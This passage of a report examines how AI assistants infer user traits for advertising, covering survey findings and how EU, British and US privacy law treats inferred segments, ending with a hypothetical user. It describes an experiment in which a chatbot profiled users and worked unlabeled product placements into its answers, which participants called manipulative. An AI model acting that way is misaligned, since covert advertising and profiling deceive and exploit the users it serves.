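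| Advertisers buy insights about a user's health | 39% | 52% |
| Credit agencies buy predictions based on budgeting chats | 20% | 59% |

Of these five scenarios, people were most concerned about the credit one, which they had thought about least. It combines an inference, a sale and a lower credit score, so the 59% may be reacting mainly to the financial harm. The researchers did not ask how people would feel about the same inference if nobody sold it.

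These scenarios were hypothetical, but Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had people use a working system in *GenAI Advertising* (later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*). They told 179 participants that the study was about a chatbot's personality. For most of them, the chatbot inferred a profile from their messages and worked products into its answers. It also showed some of these participants a "Sponsored" link, which about half of them didn't notice.

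With GPT-4o, the more capable of two models, people rated the chatbot with unlabeled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements. Some mistook the product links for sources. When asked directly about advertising, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive. One had been drafting a cover letter when the chatbot inserted a line promoting the design company Canva. A participant who opened the "Sponsored" link and saw their profile found it partly wrong but still "creepy".

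The favourable ratings don't show acceptance, because people gave them before they knew what was happening. The experiment is a better guide to hidden product placement than to ChatGPT's advertisements, which are labelled and appear below its answers. Tang and colleagues also placed an advertisement in every answer where one was at all relevant, which is more often than most services would.

People who pay for a service without advertisements might expect it to collect less about them. *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Instagram, Facebook and X. Two of the researchers used accounts with advertisements, paid for a month without them and then switched back, requesting a copy of their data at each stage. During the paid month, Facebook removed 5 of the 12 files that served only advertising and Instagram removed 4 of 7, but X removed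 none of its 6. Facebook and Instagram kept their lists of inferred categories that advertisers can target, but added no new categories. X continued to record some of the apps that a user installed or logged in to. The researchers could not tell from the files whether anyone used the data that the companies kept.

The researchers also surveyed 255 people in the European Union. Of these, 69% thought a platform should collect less data from people who pay to avoid advertisements, but only 17% thought it would. No published study appears to have made the same comparison for ChatGPT's paid plans. Ending advertisements would remove one reason to infer traits, but a provider could still infer them to personalise its answers.

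### People who accept the exchange

Some people want personalisation, or will tolerate it in return for some benefit. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants were more comfortable with inferences they found more useful (a correlation of 0.61). Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy in general averaged 3.56 out of 5 for letting ChatGPT use the inferences to improve conversations.

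Research on ordinary websites has similar findings. According to the review *Online Behavioral Advertising* (2025), Schumann, von Wangenheim and Groene found in 2014 that people were more willing to accept targeted ads if a website explained that their data paid for a free service than if it promised more relevant ads. But Jai, Burns and King found in 2013 that shoppers thought a website less fair, and were less inclined to buy from it again, if it shared their data with outside companies.

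In the survey by Mousavi and colleagues, about half of respondents said their decision to pay for an ad-free service would not change if the service still collected the same data. Of these, 28% mainly wanted to avoid ads and 27% were indifferent to data collection. Another 30% thought platforms would collect the data anyway, which sounds more like resignation than acceptance.

Acceptance seems to fall when advertisements appear inside a chatbot's answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) includes an April 2025 survey of 48 people, of whom 56% expected such advertisements within a year. Only 4% (two people) found them acceptable, and 65% found them unacceptable. The sample is too small to give precise percentages, and the survey predates advertisements in ChatGPT.

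The ChatGPT users Tran and colleagues surveyed were on average unwilling to give a chatbot access to their emails, search history or devices, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. They also preferred not to have their chats used to improve what they saw on social media.

### When people's actions don't match their answers

Of the people Tran and colleagues surveyed, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. In the British survey, only 7% had opted out of training. Some people may say they care about privacy without caring enough to act, but the surveys suggest several other explanations.

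Most of the British participants didn't know that the opt-out existed. Some people told Malki and colleagues that leaving out personal details made the answers too generic to be useful. Others had given up on protecting their privacy, such as the participant who said that "not using the app doesn't even protect you". Someone who discusses an illness because they need advice, or because they think their data is already everywhere, has not thereby agreed to anything a company might later do with that information.

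Answers about future behaviour are also unreliable. In Gumusel and colleagues' American survey, 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after using a chatbot. This is hard to compare with the 7% in Britain, because the samples were different and looking at a setting is easier than changing one, but probably not all of the 41% followed through.

Several of the surveys also included only chatbot users, so they missed people who avoid assistants because of privacy worries. This probably makes the results look more accepting than the general public is. Asking about privacy has the opposite effect, because a question about credit agencies buying chats can create a worry that the person didn't have before.

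Providers have better evidence of what people choose, because they can see how many turn off personalised advertising. That evidence would be hard to interpret in the United States, where personalisation is on by default, because someone who leaves it on may like the advertisements or may never have opened the settings page. A provider could tell these reasons apart by asking a random sample of users to choose, with neither option preselected, after showing half of them their inferred profile. If many more of the people who saw their profile refused, the others probably didn't understand what they were agreeing to.

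## How the law treats inferred segments

A user may tell an assistant about a debt or an illness without wanting the provider to draw further conclusions from it or sell those conclusions. Privacy laws make similar distinctions, but not always the ones users would make. Some protections cover only facts that people supplied themselves, some cover only sensitive subjects such as health, and some apply only when one company passes data to another.

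The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a company that holds guesses about people needs to know whether those guesses count as personal data.

### Whether a guess is personal data

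A guess about a known person is personal data even if it is wrong. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that personal data includes opinions and assessments. An Irish trainee accountant had asked to see an exam script, and the court found that the examiner's comments were the trainee's personal data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives a simpler example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The statement that green is a popular colour isn't about anyone in particular, but if somebody concludes from it that Connor likes green, that conclusion is Connor's personal data.

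*The Information Commissioner v Experian Limited* (2024), a British Upper Tribunal ruling, describes Experian's commercial segmentation, Mosaic, as a set of "non-identifiable segments". However, a Mosaic attribute becomes personal data once Experian attaches it to a person's entry in its marketing database. Likewise, a segment's name would become personal data once an assistant's provider added it to a user's account.

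The law may not cover the statistics used to assign a label. The EDPB describes a bank whose anonymous records of old loans show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. The bank uses this pattern to rate a new applicant as high risk. The rating is the applicant's personal data, but the old records remain anonymous, and the applicant has no data in them to remove.

### Whether deleting names makes a log anonymous

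Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time needed and the available technology. Deleting names from a provider's logs may therefore not be enough to make the logs anonymous.

For the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. In one of its examples, several websites send an advertising company the pages each visitor has read, with a code in place of the visitor's name. The company uses the code to build a profile and choose advertisements, so it has identified the visitors. A provider that removes names from chats but uses the chats to choose advertisements for each account has also identified its users.

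If the provider passes the logs to someone else, the EDPB proposes three tests:

- **No record isolation.** No combination of details in the data belongs to only one person.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can match the records to the same people's records elsewhere.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion about an identifiable person that depends on that person's own record and could affect their rights or interests.

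A long chat history will almost always fail the first test, because no two people type the same thousand messages. Even a few ordinary details can single someone out. In a town of 20,000 adults, about 10,000 are women, and perhaps a sixth of those, or 1,667, are in their thirties. If one in a hundred of these is a nurse and one in fifty has a particular illness, and the traits are unrelated, the expected number who fit all four is 0.33. If a chat history shows that its writer lives in the town and fits all four, she is probably the only one.

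The inference test is easier to misread. Data doesn't necessarily fail it because a model can guess age or gender from chats without names, as one did from the histories that Zaman and Garimella scrubbed of self-descriptions. A guess that an unnamed writer is a man in his twenties doesn't identify anyone. The EDPB suggests producing the data with and without a person's record. A conclusion about Anna that appears only when her chats are included came from those chats, not from general knowledge about people like her. Data that fails one of the tests may still be anonymous, but the company has to investigate further.

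Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, collected comments from the bank's shareholders and sent them to the accountancy firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* explains that, under the CJEU ruling of September 2025, such comments might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable way of identifying the writers. But the agency could identify the writers, so it should have told them when it collected the comments that Deloitte would receive them.

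A provider that sold coded logs would therefore have to tell users about the buyers, even if the buyers couldn't identify anybody. It also couldn't rely on a buyer's inability to identify users if the buyer was likely to pass the logs to a company that could identify them.

These rules are not final. The EDPB's guidelines are a draft, with comments due by 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The European Commission also tried to write its own reading of the Deloitte ruling into the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Member states rejected that wording in February 2026, after the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor had opposed it (Stalla-Bourdillon, *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, 2026). In October the member states agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for replacing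 names with codes (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### Whether guessing a sensitive trait needs explicit consent

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, and to some genetic and biometric data. A company may process such data only if an exception applies, and for advertising the only realistic one is usually the person's explicit consent. Income, age, gender and family type are not on the list, so most of the data that defines a household segment gets only ordinary protection.

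The CJEU has read Article 9 broadly. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes a Lithuanian law that required people receiving public funds to declare their interests, including information about a spouse or partner. An official body published the declarations online. In August 2022, the Court held in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* that Article 9 covered these declarations because a spouse's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, the ruling extends to anything from which a sensitive trait can be worked out by comparison or deduction.

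A year later, the Court ruled on Meta's practice of linking people's visits to other websites to their Facebook accounts. According to *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), collecting and linking data about a visit falls under Article 9 if the visit can reveal a sensitive trait of the user or anyone else. In its reasoning, the Court added that it makes no difference whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to discover it.

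Many segment labels are wrong, but a provider that mistakenly marks a healthy user as ill can't argue that the label isn't health data. It also can't easily argue that the user made the information public. Under the ruling, visiting a website doesn't make anything public, and typing something into a site does so only if the person knowingly chose to show it to an unlimited number of people. Someone who asks an assistant about a rash hasn't made that choice.

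The ruling also narrowed the alternatives to consent for ordinary personal data. A company can rely on its contract with the user only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the service. It can rely on its "legitimate interests" only if the processing is strictly necessary for them and the user's rights don't outweigh those interests. The Court held that Meta's interest in funding Facebook through personalised advertising didn't meet this test. A dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but it has to prove that people gave it freely.

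In a 2024 case about medicines sold through Amazon, the Court treated customers' orders as health data even though the medicines might have been for someone else. It held that a degree of probability was enough, but didn't say how probable a deduction must be. A spouse's name is strong evidence, while most clues in a chat log are weak. Suppose 2% of adults have an illness, and 30% of them ask an assistant about a certain medicine, compared with 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 adults, 60 people with the illness and 98 without it would ask, so only 38% of those who ask are ill.

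Rulings this broad are hard to enforce. If a weak clue is enough, almost any chat log contains health data, and even an assistant that only answers questions needs an Article 9 exception. Regulators can't enforce such a rule strictly against every service, so in practice they have to choose which inferences to pursue. A company that deliberately builds a segment of people with an illness is a much clearer target than one that stores a question about a headache.

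From 2017, Austria's postal service used social and demographic criteria to estimate people's political party preferences, a sensitive trait, and sold the resulting address data to organisations for advertising. One man was upset to learn that it had linked him to a party and claimed €1,000. In 2023 the CJEU held that a breach of the GDPR doesn't automatically entitle a person to compensation. The person must have suffered damage, but the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

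### The British case against Experian

The fullest legal test of household segmentation took place in Britain. In 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, began investigating how credit reference agencies traded in marketing data. The Society for Computers and Law's *ICO finds “widespread and systemic data protection failings” at credit reference agencies* (2020) records compulsory audits of Experian, Equifax and TransUnion. The ICO called much of the processing it found "invisible" because people didn't know the companies were collecting and using their data. It took no further action against Equifax and TransUnion but issued Experian with an enforcement notice on 12 October 2020.

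Experian's marketing database covered about 51 million adults. For each person it held a name and address and up to 13 actual facts, such as a date of birth. Experian used these and other data to calculate up to 49 further details and 370 predictions. About 25.1 million of the people were in the database because Experian's credit business had supplied their names and addresses. Experian didn't give those addresses to clients looking for new customers, but it supplied predictions about these people to clients that already had their details.

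The ICO's notice would have given Experian nine months to send a privacy notice directly to everyone whose data it had obtained from someone else, or stop using the data. Experian would also have had to stop profiling wherever people's interests outweighed its own, and check how its suppliers had obtained consent. Within three months, it would have had to rewrite its public website so that information likely to surprise people was near the front and in plain language.

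Experian appealed, arguing that better-targeted marketing benefits consumers, that the regulator had no evidence of distress, and that it would have to close its offline marketing business. The First-tier Tribunal heard six days of argument in early 2022 and took a year to decide. Much of the regulator's case depended on a statement by one official, who accepted under cross-examination that parts of it were "completely wrong, completely misleading and perverse".

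In February 2023 the tribunal decided mostly for Experian. It accepted that clients weren't interested in particular individuals and received an average of four attributes about each person. It found that the worst likely outcome was that someone would get a marketing leaflet that suited them better than a random one. It also found that a person who wanted to know about the profiling could follow links from a bank's privacy notice to the credit agencies' shared notice, and then to Experian's website.

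Only about 130,000 internet addresses had visited the site since April 2018. Even if each belonged to a different adult, that would be about one in 390 of the people in the database. The tribunal thought this partly reflected a lack of interest, and observed that nobody can be forced to read a privacy policy.

The regulator won on one point. Experian had never notified some 5.3 million people whose details came only from public sources, mainly the open electoral register. The company claimed that notifying them would take a disproportionate effort, but the tribunal rejected this and regarded the expense as a normal cost of complying with the law. Even so, it held that ordering Experian to notify all of them now would be disproportionate, citing the expense of doing so all at once, the practical difficulty of identifying these people and the lack of harm from the profiling. It also expected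 people to react to an unexpected letter with indifference, or possibly confusion or distress. However, it ordered Experian to set up a system for notifying people whose data it obtained from those sources.

The ICO appealed again. According to Decision Marketing's *ICO left with egg on its face as Experian sees off appeal*, the commissioner, John Edwards, thought the ruling amounted to "a reading down of the importance of transparency". His lawyers argued that the tribunal had concentrated on whether the profiling did harm. They said transparency exists so that people can decide whether to object, and the law gives everyone an absolute right to object to direct marketing.

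The Upper Tribunal dismissed the appeal in April 2024, although its *Press Summary* (2024) describes the first decision as "neither well-structured nor particularly well-reasoned". It could overturn that decision only for an error of law, and whether a chain of links gives people enough information is a question of fact and degree. The regulator also hadn't challenged the findings that most damaged its case, including the one about the leaflet.

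The first tribunal also held that Experian's predictions were less intrusive than actual facts because they might be wrong. This is the most important finding for inferred data, and it too went unchallenged. It is partly right, since a wrong guess that a household likes gardening reveals nothing about it. But a wrong guess can harm a person just as a right one can, and it could have harmed the people whom Durham's police wrongly rated as high risk. Experian itself describes a harm worse than an unwanted leaflet, in which a person in financial difficulty keeps seeing advertisements for online gambling. It considers this irresponsible use and restricts which companies it will supply.

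The Experian case doesn't fully settle how British law would treat an assistant's provider. It concerned offline marketing, and the tribunal distinguished Experian's work from online marketing that tracks what particular people buy. A conversation log contains people's own words, which are closer to the actual data the tribunal thought more intrusive. But a provider deals with its users directly, so it can show them a notice more easily than Experian could. If it discloses its segments in a policy one click away, the Experian rulings would help it argue that it has been open enough.

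### The European ban on some targeted advertisements

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans some advertisements even when users consent to them. Online platforms may not show advertisements based on profiling with the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR. They also may not use profiling to choose advertisements for people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors.

The ban seems to have changed what platforms do. In 2024, after civil society groups complained and the European Commission asked for information, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target European users by their membership of LinkedIn groups. Advertisers could have used membership of a group for people with a particular illness or religion to target people with that trait.

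The rule on minors seems to work for the advertisements it covers. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, created three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with one simulated minor and one adult with the same interests. Over ten days they collected 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were commercial. TikTok showed the minors few formal advertisements, and those it did show were not matched to their interests.

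Other commercial videos did match the accounts' interests. The DSA defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to promote, so a video that a brand pays an influencer to make isn't one. These videos matched five to eight times more strongly than formal advertisements shown to adults, and most strongly when the creator hadn't disclosed the payment. The exact ratios are uncertain because the study used only three pairs of accounts and a model labelled the videos. TikTok's recommendation system also matches ordinary videos to people's interests, so the result doesn't show that it singles out commercial ones.

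The same gap could matter for assistants. If an assistant recommends an expensive product because it has profiled the user as rich, and nobody has paid for the recommendation, the DSA's advertising rules don't apply. It is also unclear whether they apply to advertisements beside a private chat. The rules cover online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store users' information and spread it to the public, and a chat with an assistant normally stays private.

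Solarova and colleagues didn't test the ban on using sensitive data, which is harder to check from outside. A researcher would need accounts that had revealed an illness and would have to show that the advertisements were based on the profile. An advertisement for a glucose monitor beside a question about diabetes could be based on the question alone.

### American rules on inferences and their sale

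The United States relies mainly on state laws and consumer-protection regulators. California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information if a company uses them to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general confirmed that consumers can ask to see inferences that a company made for its own use, though the company doesn't have to reveal its method if that is a trade secret. Under the opinion, the rule doesn't cover a company that works out someone's full postal code to deliver a parcel, because it isn't building a profile.

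People in California can tell a company to stop selling or sharing their personal information. Selling includes exchanging the information for anything valuable, and sharing means passing it to another company for advertising based on activity across different businesses. OpenAI is probably doing neither when it uses its own users' chats to choose advertisements without giving advertisers the data. An online shop that sends OpenAI a record of a visitor's browsing is more likely to be sharing, and the duty to honour the visitor's refusal falls first on the shop.

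In 2025 the publisher Healthline agreed to pay California $1.55 million to settle the attorney general's allegations that it had kept sharing data with advertisers after readers opted out. The data allegedly included the titles of articles that suggested a reader had just received a diagnosis. Buchodi found similar page addresses in the data that websites send to OpenAI.

Health data gets more protection. Californians can limit how companies use sensitive information about them, but only if the company uses it to infer characteristics. The limit therefore applies to a provider that uses a question about an illness to build a segment, but not to one that reads the question only to answer it. Washington State's law on health data, in force since 2024, explicitly covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning.

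California also lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers through a state website. Brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August 2026 and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. The fine is $200 per request per day, so a broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. The system applies to companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. It could apply to a broker that bought an assistant's user segments, but usually not to the provider that made them.

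Nationally, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Four of its cases from 2024 concerned brokers that followed people's phones:

| Company | What the FTC alleged about segments |
|---|---|
| X-Mode | It made a segment of people in the Columbus, Ohio area who had visited certain medical specialists and then a pharmacy or infusion centre |
| InMarket | It sorted people into almost 2,000 segments, including "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy" |
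| Gravy Analytics | It sold inferences about people's health, politics and religion |
| Mobilewalla | It made segments of pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers |

All four companies settled. The orders restrict the use or sale of sensitive location data, and InMarket may not sell products that categorise people by their visits to sensitive places. The FTC argued that people couldn't reasonably avoid a harm they didn't know about.

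The FTC's commissioners disagreed about whether categorising people was itself unlawful. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025, supported the claims about selling precise location data without proper consent. He dissented from the claims about sensitive categories because he argued that the law doesn't forbid a company to draw conclusions from data it obtained lawfully. On that view, an AI provider whose users typed their messages willingly would have less to fear from the FTC, provided it kept its promises. In 2023 the FTC made BetterHelp, an online therapy service, pay $7.8 million because it had promised to keep clients' information private but gave their email addresses to Facebook and others for advertising.

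Some rules now deal with chatbots directly. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (November 2024) warned that companies might use people's health questions for targeted advertising. ChatGPT had no advertisements at the time. A 2025 Utah law bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling users' messages or using them to decide which products to advertise, but it doesn't focus on general assistants. In September 2025 the FTC, as part of a study and without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots use what people tell them.

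### The argument for a right to reasonable inferences

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argues that European law protects the data people supply much better than the conclusions companies draw from it. People have the right to take their data to another service, but only the data they provided. They can easily use the right to correct data to fix a wrong date of birth, but they have no record against which to check a prediction such as "likely to miss payments". Companies can also refuse to explain their methods by claiming trade secrets.

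Wachter and Mittelstadt's main legal evidence was a 2014 CJEU ruling on people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands and asked to see the official analysis of their cases. The Court held that the facts in the analysis were personal data but the analysis itself was not. In its 2017 exam ruling, the Court took a wider view of personal data, though it also held that the right to correct data didn't allow a candidate to change wrong answers. Wachter and Mittelstadt concluded that data protection law, as the Court read it, lets people check what goes into a decision but gives them little control over the reasoning.

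"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a new right for high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and affect important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify using that kind of data and show that the inference is relevant to its purpose and that its method is statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the result.

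The courts have since closed part of the gap. The rulings on spouses' names, Facebook and medicines all extend Article 9 to inferences. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The GDPR generally forbids such decisions when they significantly affect people, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2025 the Court added that a person can demand an understandable explanation of how such a score was produced, and that a regulator or court must weigh any claim of trade secrecy.

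These rulings help least with ordinary marketing segments, which don't usually involve a decision as serious as refusing credit. The British tribunal treated the unreliability of Experian's predictions as a point in the company's favour. Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, that unreliability would count against the company, at least for high-risk inferences.

Two legal scholars have raised good objections to extending the law further. Nadezhda Purtova argued in *The law of everything* (2018) that if nearly all information becomes personal data, the GDPR's duties will be too heavy for anyone to follow properly. Daniel Solove argued in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that a list of sensitive categories can't work because companies can infer sensitive traits from ordinary data, and that the law should look at how companies use data and the harm they cause. Under Solove's approach, a company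 could use a segment of people with diabetes for a health campaign but not to set insurance prices.

A right to challenge inferences can also be hard to use, because a person may have to prove a label wrong by supplying the fact that the company was guessing at, just as adults whom ChatGPT takes for teenagers have to prove their age. A right to have the label deleted without giving a reason avoids this problem. The GDPR already comes close for marketing, because a company must stop using someone's data for that purpose when they object.

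### One user under these rules

Helen, a hypothetical user of a free assistant, asks it in one month about insulin doses, cheap meals for people with diabetes, and how to ask an energy supplier for more time to pay. The provider labels her account "probable diabetes" and "low income", puts her in a segment of users with both labels, and sells the segment to a lender and a food supplement company.

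In the EU, both labels are Helen's personal data. The provider needs her explicit consent for the diabetes label, and also for the segment, because it combines the two traits. The income label alone wouldn't fall under Article 9, but the provider would still need a lawful basis for using it. After the ruling on Facebook, that basis would probably have to be consent as well.

Suppose Helen was asking for her brother, who has diabetes and lives with her. The label on her account is wrong, but it is still health data, and her questions also reveal something about his health. She can't consent on his behalf. If the lender relies heavily on the income label to refuse her a loan, she can invoke the SCHUFA ruling and ask for an explanation.

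In Britain, the diabetes label falls under Article 9 of the UK GDPR, though courts there aren't bound by the CJEU's rulings on inference because those came after Brexit. The income label has less protection. If the lender used it only to post her a leaflet, the provider could cite the Experian rulings and argue that its legitimate interests and a clear privacy notice were enough.

In California, Helen can ask to see both labels, limit the use of the one about her health, and stop the sale of both. She may have more trouble deleting them, because the state's general right to deletion covers information that a company collected from the consumer. The provider could delete her messages but keep the labels, arguing that it produced them itself. If the lender used the income label to decide whether she qualified for credit, federal law on credit reports could also apply, and she could dispute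 the label's accuracy.

Helen may never learn that the segment exists. If a loan offer arrives, she can ask the lender where it got her details. European and British law require the lender to give her any information it has about the source. California law requires it to disclose only the categories of sources, so the answer there might be "data providers".
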